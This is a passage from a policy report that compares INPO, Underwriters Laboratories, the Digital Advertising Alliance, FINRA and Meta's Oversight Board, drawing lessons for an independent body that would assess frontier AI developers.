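INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. At Everett's request it formed a panel of five industry advisers, and in August 1987 Pate briefed a committee of the company's board. He said the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but its effects were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. In September INPO lowered the rating to 5 again. Company executives, meanwhile, told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC rejected this, and a spokesman quoted in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called its chairman's rebuke the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had heard the chairman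 give.

In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation files. After Pate insisted, it let one INPO manager see them. In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the crews' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed people at the plant but apparently nobody at head office. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials.

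John Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC with a reply that accepted full responsibility but said that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Everett told employees in Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* that a change of culture had to begin "at the very top", roughly what Pate had been telling the company.

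This is fairly good evidence that peers can diagnose bad management early and judge whether a proposed remedy will last. But stopping the plant and punishing individuals required legal power. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recommended that the NRC act against the operators as well as the company. INPO's advice was not always convincing, either. Pate objected that the company was adding too many monitors and committees, which would weaken its managers' sense of responsibility, and noted that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers. Yet those engineers exposed the misconduct that periodic evaluations had missed, because they were in the control room every shift.

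### How much of the improvement is INPO's

American reactors run much better than they did in INPO's early years. At the end of 2024, by INPO's figures, the median plant was capable of producing more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. Unplanned and extended shutdowns are much rarer. But progress has been uneven. In 2003 INPO began a new series of inspections after leaks corroded parts of reactor cooling systems, and emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

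It is harder to show that INPO caused these gains. Researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with other chemical companies, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. Government oversight also became tougher. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that plants became safer as the industry lost the favourable regulatory and political treatment it had enjoyed after 1954. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture and the NRC along with INPO.

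Rees considers INPO a major force behind the improvement. A 1998 MIT study, described in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), gives his view some quantitative support. The study modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model cannot fully separate INPO from everything else that changed, but the result makes sense because INPO spread methods that often saved utilities money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO probably deserves substantial credit, especially for reliability. It is much less clear how well it would have done with precautions that brought utilities no return.

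### What confidentiality buys

INPO's members may not distribute its reports outside their own organisations and are supposed to keep the reports out of litigation. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. This is plausible, since an engineer will more readily admit a shortcut to a visiting peer than to someone whose notes could appear in a lawsuit. But despite this confidentiality, Philadelphia Electric's executives resisted showing their investigation files even to INPO, and the company's president resigned only after INPO's criticisms became public.

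The public has to take INPO's strictness largely on trust. According to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), people outside the utilities sometimes do not understand what INPO contributes. The NRC partly fills the gap by publishing its own assessments. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), the NRC put 85 of 94 reactors in its top category for 2024 and the other nine in the second. These assessments help show whether plants meet federal requirements, but they reveal little about which plants INPO thinks are in decline.

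INPO is more open with the regulator. It shares some operating data with the NRC, whose staff may observe certain evaluations if the utility agrees. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. An AI body could reasonably keep interviews and technical vulnerabilities private on similar terms. It would have a weaker case for hiding its overall verdicts, because no federal agency publishes comparable safety ratings of frontier developers.

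### A harder test among competitors

For most of INPO's history, utilities generally sold power in separate territories and seldom competed, so one could explain a failed pump to another without losing customers. INPO notes that utilities now compete in some places and still share information, which is mildly encouraging. But frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers almost everywhere, and a full account of a safety failure may reveal how a company trains its models.

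Utilities also needed a licence, which gave the NRC the power it used at Peach Bottom. American AI developers need no comparable federal licence to train or release a model. The nuclear industry also had a clear idea of the accident it feared. Engineers know many of the ways a reactor can lose cooling and damage its core, so evaluators can check each plant for the warning signs. AI assessors have to consider many possible harms, and there is much less agreement about the warning signs.

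New reactor companies are a test of whether INPO's model can survive among competitors. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen INPO's effect on reliability and are more likely to see it as red tape. Jack Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the large utilities control it and have little reason to welcome competitors. But Oklo hoped to join the supplier scheme, and TerraPower has since become a full member of INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Others may follow once they need insurance, because insurers use INPO's practices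 to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

The regulator behind INPO is also shrinking. In the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump's nuclear renaissance*, an NRC commissioner says the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's evaluations are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. Peach Bottom is a reason to be wary of this argument. When private oversight works well, public oversight can look redundant, even if companies take the private body seriously partly because a regulator backs it.

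Better safety did not revive construction either. Hall points out in Free Systems that self-governance can build credibility without preserving companies' room to innovate. The two reactors that recently began operating at Vogtle in Georgia were rare exceptions to what Breakthrough Journal's *Five “Pro-Nuclear But” Myths* calls "a generation of decline and stagnation". The article blames that decline on stifling regulation and on conventional reactors that nobody wanted to build. INPO is unlikely to be the main cause, since it evaluates operating plants and does not license new designs. Devanney does criticise it for having no mechanism to weigh safety against cost, and an AI body could share this weakness if its assessors were held responsible only for accidents. Even without that weakness, an AI body might help developers keep operating their existing models but do little to win public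 support for building more powerful ones.

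## Underwriters Laboratories and the Digital Advertising Alliance: pressure from insurers, buyers and consumer law

A nuclear utility that ignored INPO was still regulated by a federal agency that could close its plant. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies products from electric irons to smoke alarms, started without the support of such an agency. Its early backers were fire insurers, who would have to pay for electrical fires but did not know how dangerous electricity was.

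In 1892 the insurers of the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing cover because its builders were running miles of untested wiring through buildings of jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, and wrote the policies based partly on his inspections. Merrill then opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station in 1894, with support from insurers and some makers of electrical equipment, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories.

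UL sent favourable test results to insurance organisations, which could use them to judge how risky a building was. From 1906 it also issued labels for products that passed, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches were as safe as the sample. At that stage a manufacturer needed the label mainly if its customers' insurers cared about it.

Building codes made the label much harder to avoid. UL helped insurers develop such codes after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, according to the company profile *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. UL (2015) tells code officials that model electrical, building and fire codes often call for listed or labelled equipment. ULSE, its sister organisation for standards, says that nearly every state's building code requires smoke alarms certified to a UL standard. Hall writes in Free Systems that retailers also relied on UL certification.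 A manufacturer that thought the tests pointless could therefore still need the label to get builders to install its product and shops to stock it.

Calling this pressure private is slightly inaccurate, because a model code becomes law when a state or city adopts it. Much of the pressure therefore came from public authority, even though UL never needed a statute of its own.

### Who paid for the tests

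Insurers contributed heavily to UL in its early years, but in 1917 it separated its finances from their national board and relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. This arrangement looks like the conflict of interest that worries critics of industry-funded AI assessors. UL reduced the conflict by charging the same whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed. It also declined to consult on failed products, and its findings needed approval from councils of outside experts, many of them insurers with no business interest in the product.

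UL's bargaining position probably mattered as much as these rules. Once insurers relied on the label, a manufacturer could not easily punish a strict laboratory by taking its business elsewhere. UL issued about 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923. An AI assessor would be in a far weaker position if it depended on two or three developers for its income and nobody else asked for its certificate.

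Testing backed by insurers can also miss harms that insurers don't pay for. In UL's first official test, in March 1894, Merrill found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. The authorised history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, where it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The insurers behind UL paid for fires, so its engineers looked for fire hazards. AI insurers would likewise have good reason to look for losses that lead to claims, and much less reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over.

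### A pledge the government can enforce

Online advertisers found a way to attach consequences to broken promises without insurers. The industry's code dates from 2009 and covers companies that track people across websites to choose which ads to show them. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of the main American advertising associations, is responsible for it. Companies must tell people about the tracking when it happens, offer an easy way to opt out and state publicly that they follow the code.

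The public statement gives the code its legal force, because a company that makes the statement and then breaks the code falls under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, the ban on deceptive practices that Hall would also use for AI.

The DAA left enforcement to a separate Accountability Program, which the non-profit BBB National Programs now runs. Antitrust law was a possible obstacle to enforcement, as it had been for the chemical association when members ignored Responsible Care. But according to the law firm Reed Smith (2011), the FTC's Bureau of Competition wrote in August 2011 that it had "no present intention to challenge" the programme. AI developers should consider asking for a similar letter before they start judging one another.

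In a 2023 case, a consumer complained that Sonobi, an advertising technology company, was ignoring people's choice to opt out. The industry's opt-out tool records that choice in a small file, or cookie. The programme's staff tested Sonobi's system on several devices and found that its servers kept overwriting this cookie. The servers replaced it with a new personal identifier, so the tracking resumed, according to BBB National Programs' *Digital Advertising & Consumer Privacy* (2024). After receiving the programme's inquiry, Sonobi found and corrected an error in its software. The programme confirmed that the opt-out now worked and announced the result in December. The announcement, BBB National Programs' *Privacy Watchdog Brings Sonobi into Compliance with Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (2023), mentions no penalty.

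Sonobi also added a statement to its privacy policy that it follows the DAA's code, which may matter more in the long run than the repair. The policy's section on opting out had lacked one, so the FTC had less to hold the company to. Audiomob, a London company whose audio advertisements offered no clear way to opt out, added a similar statement after an investigation described in BBB National Programs' *Final Decision* (2026). Through cases like these, the programme obtains the public promises that enforcement under Section 5 depends on.

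Hall writes that the DAA has issued more than 120 compliance actions. The case numbers support this, since Audiomob's is number 147, but they include cases that the programme closed without naming anyone. BBB National Programs' *Administrative Closure* (2025), for example, concerns an unidentified consumer goods company that was already fixing its website when the programme came across it. The list in BBB National Programs' *DAAP Decisions and Guidance*, which runs to case 144, contains 98 formal reviews that name a company and seven shorter notices about companies that had already begun to comply. The formal reviews have averaged six or seven a year since 2011, which is few for an industry of this size.

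### When a company refuses

If a company refuses to cooperate, the programme can publicise the refusal and refer the company to a government agency. It first did so in 2014, when SunTrust Bank declined to take part, saying that government examinations already used up the resources it had set aside for such reviews. BBB National Programs' *SunTrust Bank Referred to the CFPB for Refusal to Participate in Self-Regulation* (2014) reports that the previous 32 formal inquiries had all ended in compliance.

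A later referral led to a penalty. HyperBeard, which made the mobile game KleptoCats, did not respond to repeated inquiries about data collection from children, and the Council of Better Business Bureaus announced in March 2019 that it had been referred to the FTC (*Self-Regulatory Watchdogs Refer App Developer HyperBeard to Federal Trade Commission*, 2019). The FTC thanked the programme when it settled the case in 2020. The settlement imposed a $4 million penalty, suspended once HyperBeard had paid $150,000, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC COPPA Settlement Shows Ongoing Rift Over Privacy Harm*. The case is good evidence that a private body can bring offenders to a regulator's attention. But because the FTC sued under the children's privacy law and not over a broken pledge, the case does not show what the consequences of breaking the code would have been.

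Google's $22.5 million settlement in 2012 comes closer. The FTC accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and noted that Google claimed to belong to the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a member of the DAA with its own code of conduct. But JD Supra's *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims* explains that the charge about the code rested on an earlier settlement, in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent its compliance with privacy programmes. FTC (2012) confirms that the fine was for violating that settlement. Under Section 5, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. An AI developer that broke a safety pledge for the first time might therefore face little more than an order to keep it in future, perhaps long after the model had gone on sale.

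### What deception law cannot reach

Deception law also lets companies choose which commitments they are held to. The FTC has almost nothing to test if a developer promises to take safety seriously, whereas a breach is easy to identify if the developer promises not to release a model until a named assessor has reported. A developer can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic announced the changes to its scaling policy, so it would be hard to call its later conduct deceptive merely because the old policy had promised more.

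The bigger gap is that a company can avoid making any promise. The Accountability Program can investigate advertisers that never endorsed the code, according to Kelley Drye's *Accountability Program Issues Six Decisions on OBA Practices*, but refusing to join is not itself deceptive. Hall is right that Section 5 is available without new legislation, and it works as a backstop against members that break their promises. On its own, though, it does little about free-riders, and because members risk liability if they break the code, a cautious lawyer might conclude that staying out is safest.

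The advertising code also required little of its members. It allows tracking unless a person objects. According to Inside Privacy's *Self-Regulatory Council Releases Enforcement Decisions*, the companies' opt-outs expired before the required five years in four of the programme's first six cases. In the other two, people could not use the opt-outs because buttons or links were missing. Those cases came in 2011, while Congress and the FTC were considering the future of self-regulation. That year Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, called the opt-out system "bogus" and called for a law giving people a way to refuse tracking. Citing a study of 64 NAI members by Stanford researchers, it claimed that a significant number were breaking the rules. Some states now require more. NAI (2026) describes a California decision that a business cannot meet its legal duty by linking only to a third party's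 opt-out tool.

### Clouds, buyers and insurers

Customers and insurers can put pressure on a developer that has made no commitments, because they can refuse to do business with it. For AI, the most powerful form of this pressure is still a proposal. Hall suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could require developers to participate in an independent successor to Project Glasswing before giving them access to their cloud platforms. Developers that don't participate would lose the main route to business customers.

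Cloud companies would be awkward enforcers because they have a stake in frontier AI themselves. Google sells its own models, Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so excluding another developer could look like an attempt to suppress competition. At a minimum, an independent body would have to decide which developers qualified. Even then, a developer with its own data centres could sell directly to customers, and one that publishes its model for download would be almost impossible to exclude.

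Corporate buyers already exert some pressure. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, says that companies require evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when they assess suppliers. The claim is plausible, although the foundation had reason to stress this demand because it was launching a project to meet it. But each buyer can ask for different evidence, which weakens the pressure. The US government is a big enough customer to favour a common certificate, and agencies could require one in their contracts. Hall notes that the government has already declared one supplier, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk". A published requirement for every developer would be more predictable than singling out suppliers, though a new administration could drop it.

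Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, while specialists such as Armilla AI sell cover for AI risks. An exclusion alone does not reward caution, because careful and careless companies both lose cover. It becomes an incentive only if a certificate can restore cover or lower premiums, much as INPO's evaluations affect utilities' premiums. Armilla's chief executive argues that credible, shared criteria would make AI systems more insurable. This is a reasonable prediction, but the market does not yet work this way.

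Even a working insurance market would affect a hospital or a small software company more than a frontier developer, which can absorb ordinary losses and could not buy enough cover for a catastrophe. Assessors would also have a harder job than Merrill did. He had little experience of electrical fires to draw on, but his staff could test hazards directly, for example by putting a light bulb against a paper lampshade.

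### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, a new Linux Foundation project, is trying to write the shared criteria. It launched on 17 June 2026 with 13 members, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Appia plans to publish open specifications that turn international standards into requirements an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the specifications as a way for third parties to check that developers conform.

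Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, another adapts it to evaluate candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer configures it. Under Appia's scheme, each would produce evidence for its own part, and the others could reuse it. This could avoid much duplicated testing, but a lenient assessment of the original model would affect every product built on it.

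Clubic objects that Appia's founders are writing rules they will have to follow, and Nemko Digital, a founder that assesses AI systems, confirms that members write the specifications. UL kept people with a business interest off the councils that approved its findings. Appia has weaker protection against conflicts of interest, though outsiders will be able to read its specifications and it plans an advisory council with academics, governments and civil society. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September by the digital rights group CDT, warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

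Appia's specifications will also have to cover products that change after certification. UL's inspectors could compare this month's electric iron with last month's, but a developer can retrain a model without changing its name. The European standards body ETSI has published a method for checking systems that change. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes automated checks that compare logs and test results with set thresholds, both on a schedule and after events such as a model update. A company can use the method to assess itself or open the results to an outside auditor, so buyers would still have to insist on an outside audit.

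Several of Appia's founders could insist that AI suppliers meet its specifications. Microsoft and Google run cloud platforms, Mastercard and Siemens use AI in their businesses, and Armilla insures it. All five welcomed the project in their launch statements, but none committed to turning away a supplier that failed to meet the specifications.

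## FINRA: compulsory membership under a government regulator

Federal law requires almost all American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to belong to FINRA in order to trade, whereas a company that ignores Appia's specifications can still sell AI. FINRA is a private corporation that writes rules for about 3,200 firms, inspects them and can put them out of business. According to TechCentral, it is the model for the AI standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed.

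### How membership became compulsory

In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024), a case about FINRA's powers, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court traced the securities industry's self-policing to 1791. That year a group of New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and stopped dealing with anyone who broke them. Stock exchanges later added entry requirements, hearings and expulsion. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC and put the exchanges under its supervision, but many dealers traded outside the exchanges, and the agency was too small to police them.

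Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 instead of enlarging the SEC. The Act let securities dealers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was the first to register, in 1939. Joining was voluntary, but the Act allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another.

From 1975 the law required the NASD to get the SEC's approval before changing a rule, and allowed the SEC to rewrite the NASD's rules. In 1983 Congress made NASD membership compulsory for virtually all securities traders. The NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

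### The price-quoting scandal

For much of its history the NASD also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of its members made their money. Nasdaq dealers quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference, known as the spread. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, in their quotes for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. If every quote is an even eighth, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those quotes paid the dealers at least $250, which competition might have cut to $125.

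Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen immediately began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Such a sudden change is hard to explain unless the dealers had been following an understanding.

In August 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had pressed one another to keep to the convention, and that the NASD had known about it and failed to act. The NASD met most of Hall's conditions on paper, but its most influential members were profiting from the practice. Two academics, rather than the NASD or the SEC, exposed the problem using price data.

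The NASD moved regulation into a separate subsidiary in 1996, gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board, and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It later sold Nasdaq, completing the separation in 2006. These changes were a sensible answer to the conflict between policing a market and promoting it. An AI body would recreate that conflict if it judged developers' models while also earning money from their sales.

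### Who pays and who governs

FINRA still depends on the industry for money and receives none from taxpayers. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60 percent came from regulatory fees, which rise with trading volumes and firms' income. Another 23 percent came from charges for services such as qualification exams, and 17 percent came from contract work, including services for other regulators.

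FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, equal to about 4.5 percent of operating revenue. FINRA can spend this money only with its board's approval and only on specified purposes, such as investor education, so it has little financial reason to punish firms unnecessarily. In the same year, the board gave members $150 million in rebates, about twice the total in fines.

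Compulsory membership makes this funding safer than it looks. A broker-dealer cannot stop paying after an unwelcome inspection without leaving the business, and FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC. A voluntary AI body would need some other protection, such as the irrevocable funding that Yoshino and Lemos recommend.

FINRA's board combines representatives of member firms with public governors, and its by-laws require the public governors to be in the majority. People from the industry still have considerable influence, because they sit on advisory committees and can help judge some disciplinary cases. FINRA argues that it needs their expertise. This is reasonable, but its predecessor, the NASD, could have made the same argument in 1994, when Nasdaq market makers were accused of colluding to keep spreads wide.

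### From draft to binding rule

A new rule normally needs a vote of FINRA's board, which approved three proposals at its December 2025 meeting, according to FINRA. FINRA then files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment and decides whether to approve it.

One recent rule dealt with supervisors who work from home, as many did during the pandemic. Under the old rules, their homes could count as offices that firms had to inspect every year. In July 2022 FINRA proposed treating many of these homes as lower-risk locations, which firms could usually inspect every three years. It withdrew the proposal and filed a revised version in March 2023. The SEC approved that version in November, and it took effect in June 2024.

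The process took nearly two years and gave outsiders a chance to object before FINRA could bind anyone. A delay that is tolerable for office inspections would be a serious problem for AI tests, because developers release new models so often. An AI body would probably need an agency to approve general standards but leave individual tests to the body's own technical staff.

### A disciplinary case

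Eric Smith controlled a Michigan company that owned a small broker-dealer, but he refused to register with FINRA himself. In 2015 he sold notes to prop up the company, using documents that misrepresented its finances and prospects, and personally raised $130,000 from four investors. A routine FINRA examination and investor complaints exposed what he had done, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. SEC* (2026).

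FINRA's enforcement department investigated and filed a complaint on 4 August 2017 (FINRA, 2020). In January 2019 a hearing panel found that Smith had knowingly misled investors, and it barred him from the industry (FINRA, *Department of Enforcement v. CSSC Brokerage Services, Inc. and Eric S. Smith*, 2019). He lost again before FINRA's internal appeal body in September 2020, then took the case to the SEC (Smith, *Application of Eric S. Smith for Review of Disciplinary Action*, 2020).

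The SEC took nearly four years to decide Eric Smith's application. Its *Order Extending Time to Issue Decision* (2022) moved the deadline to October 2022, but the agency did not rule until August 2024, when *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024) upheld the bar and an order to repay investors. Smith went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that FINRA had no authority over someone who had never joined. The court rejected this argument in March 2026 because the law also covers anyone who controls a member firm. It reached the same result in an amended opinion in June, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), and declined to rehear the case in July, according to Bantz's *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (2026).

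More than eight and a half years passed between FINRA's complaint and the first court ruling. Smith had several chances to challenge the decision, but a company with a good defence might not survive long enough to use them. FINRA also depends on the SEC when someone ignores its penalties, because FINRA cannot itself ask a federal court to enforce them.

### Leniency, secrecy and accountability

FINRA's own figures, from its 2025 report and FINRA's *Key Statistics*, show that it punishes many more individuals than firms.

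| Sanction | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals barred | 246 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restitution ordered | $25.2 million | $24.0 million | $17.1 million |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 a year earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). By the firm's count, fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). A single $26 million fine on Robinhood accounted for the increase, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Without it, total fines would have fallen by 15 percent.

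Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or weaker policing. FINRA says it helps firms correct problems early through informal resolution instead of waiting for formal proceedings, which is a fair defence because preventing misconduct leaves less to punish. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement in 2025. Still, FINRA planned to cut its operating expenses for 2026 by roughly 10 percent from the 2025 budget, so its ability to detect serious misconduct deserves watching. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports that small-firm executives believe FINRA singles them out because they lack the resources to fight back.

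Critics also object to FINRA's secrecy. Because FINRA is a private corporation, the federal freedom of information law does not give the public a right to its files. FINRA responds that it publishes audited accounts, a budget summary and a report on how it spends fines. These documents cover its finances but reveal little about why it drops an investigation. FINRA is more open about disciplinary cases. It releases complaints and decisions on request, and customers can look up a firm's history in a free database called BrokerCheck. The public can therefore learn far more about a badly run broker than about a nuclear plant that INPO has rated poorly.

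The complaint about accountability is stronger. In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a campaign group, describes its brief supporting the broker Frank Black and argues that FINRA investigates and prosecutes with almost no SEC supervision. Black spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, says in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record compiled inside FINRA.

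FINRA replies that it answers to Congress and that the SEC examines its budget, governance and regulatory work. Kennedy's description goes too far, because the SEC can overturn FINRA's decisions. In 2021 it set aside every violation and penalty in a case against Scottsdale Capital Advisors. But the SEC's supervision can be careless. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026) reports that an appeals court faulted the SEC for a "boilerplate" refusal to reconsider FINRA's arbitration rules.

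### Alpine and the power to exclude

Alpine Securities, an affiliate of Scottsdale, has brought the most important recent challenge to FINRA's powers. Alpine had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the new fee was unreasonable and that Alpine had misused customers' assets. The panel ordered that Alpine be expelled, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop charging the fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold, and sued FINRA in October 2022.

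In April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of violating the order on fees more than 35,000 times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. An expulsion ordered in such a proceeding would take effect immediately. Alpine could ask the SEC to suspend the expulsion during an appeal, but the SEC treated suspension as an extraordinary remedy and sometimes took weeks or months to decide.

Alpine argued that Congress had given a private body too much power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help to regulate an industry only if a government agency can approve, reject or change its decisions. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that immediate expulsion probably broke this rule. Federal law stops an expelled firm from trading, so a firm with no other business could collapse before the SEC considered whether FINRA's decision was right. The court therefore temporarily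 barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review had run out. It let FINRA continue the proceeding and impose lesser penalties, since FINRA can return a fine or lift an order later. One judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims, largely because the SEC can review FINRA's rules and decisions. She said the eighth, a demand for a jury trial, should go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer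 said it would appeal.

The jury question may prove more dangerous to FINRA. The Sixth Circuit could not decide it in Smith's case because he had not raised it before the SEC, but the court wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. In October 2026 a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a similar case, arguing that raising the issue with the SEC was futile (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

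If Congress made a private body's approval a condition of selling an AI model, an agency would probably need to review the merits of a permanent exclusion before it took effect. It is less clear whether a temporary hold on one model would also need prior review. The body can lift a hold, as FINRA can return a fine, but it cannot restore a lead that the developer has lost to competitors. Large developers such as Google also have other income, so they would find it harder than Alpine did to show that exclusion would destroy them.

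A voluntary body would face less risk under this doctrine, because a developer it expelled could still lawfully sell its models. Its penalties would also be easier to defend in court, because members would have consented to them. The Sixth Circuit noted that courts had traditionally tolerated private discipline in the securities industry because members had agreed to it by contract. Compulsory membership makes FINRA hard to escape, but it also weakens the argument that brokers have agreed to give up their right to a court.

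### What a voluntary body cannot copy

AI developers could adopt much of FINRA's design by agreement, including a public majority on the board, regular inspections, published decisions and limits on how the body spends fines. Other features depend on federal law.

| FINRA's legal advantage | Nearest voluntary substitute |
|---|---|
| Firms must join before they can trade | Customers, insurers or cloud companies refuse to deal with outsiders |
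| Rules also cover people who control a member but never joined | Contracts that each company and its owners sign |
| Expulsion shuts a firm out of the market | Loss of membership or a certificate |
| The SEC approves rules and can rewrite them | An outside panel with a veto under the body's charter |
| The SEC and federal courts hear appeals | Private arbitration |
| The SEC can ask a court to enforce penalties | A lawsuit for breach of contract |

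FINRA also claims a legal protection that an AI body might not get. It claimed absolute immunity when two broker-dealers sued it for allegedly interfering with their applications to join Nasdaq, though they dispute that claim (Ruscoe, 2026, *FINRA's 'Absolute Immunity' Claim Fails, Broker-Dealers Say*). Courts have generally granted securities self-regulators such immunity when they perform regulatory duties that would otherwise fall to the government. A voluntary AI body would have a much weaker claim to it, so developers that received bad assessments could threaten it with expensive lawsuits.

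## Meta's Oversight Board: independence from the company that created it

Meta's Oversight Board has almost none of FINRA's legal advantages. No statute created it, no agency supervises it, and Meta could lawfully run its platforms without it. Its authority comes from a charter in which Meta promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, and from money that Meta placed in a trust. It is therefore the closest existing model for an overseer that AI developers could set up without waiting for Congress.

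Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the plan for the board in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) traces the decision largely to the fake Russian content that flooded users' feeds before the 2016 US presidential election. The first members took office in 2020 and issued their first rulings in January 2021.

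### The charter, the trust and the members

The charter, published in 2019, sets out the board's membership, its powers and Meta's obligations to it. Meta must approve changes to the governing documents, according to Engadget's April 2026 report *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta can therefore block changes to what the board may rule on, though it has no vote on the rulings themselves.

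Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after a decision it dislikes. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

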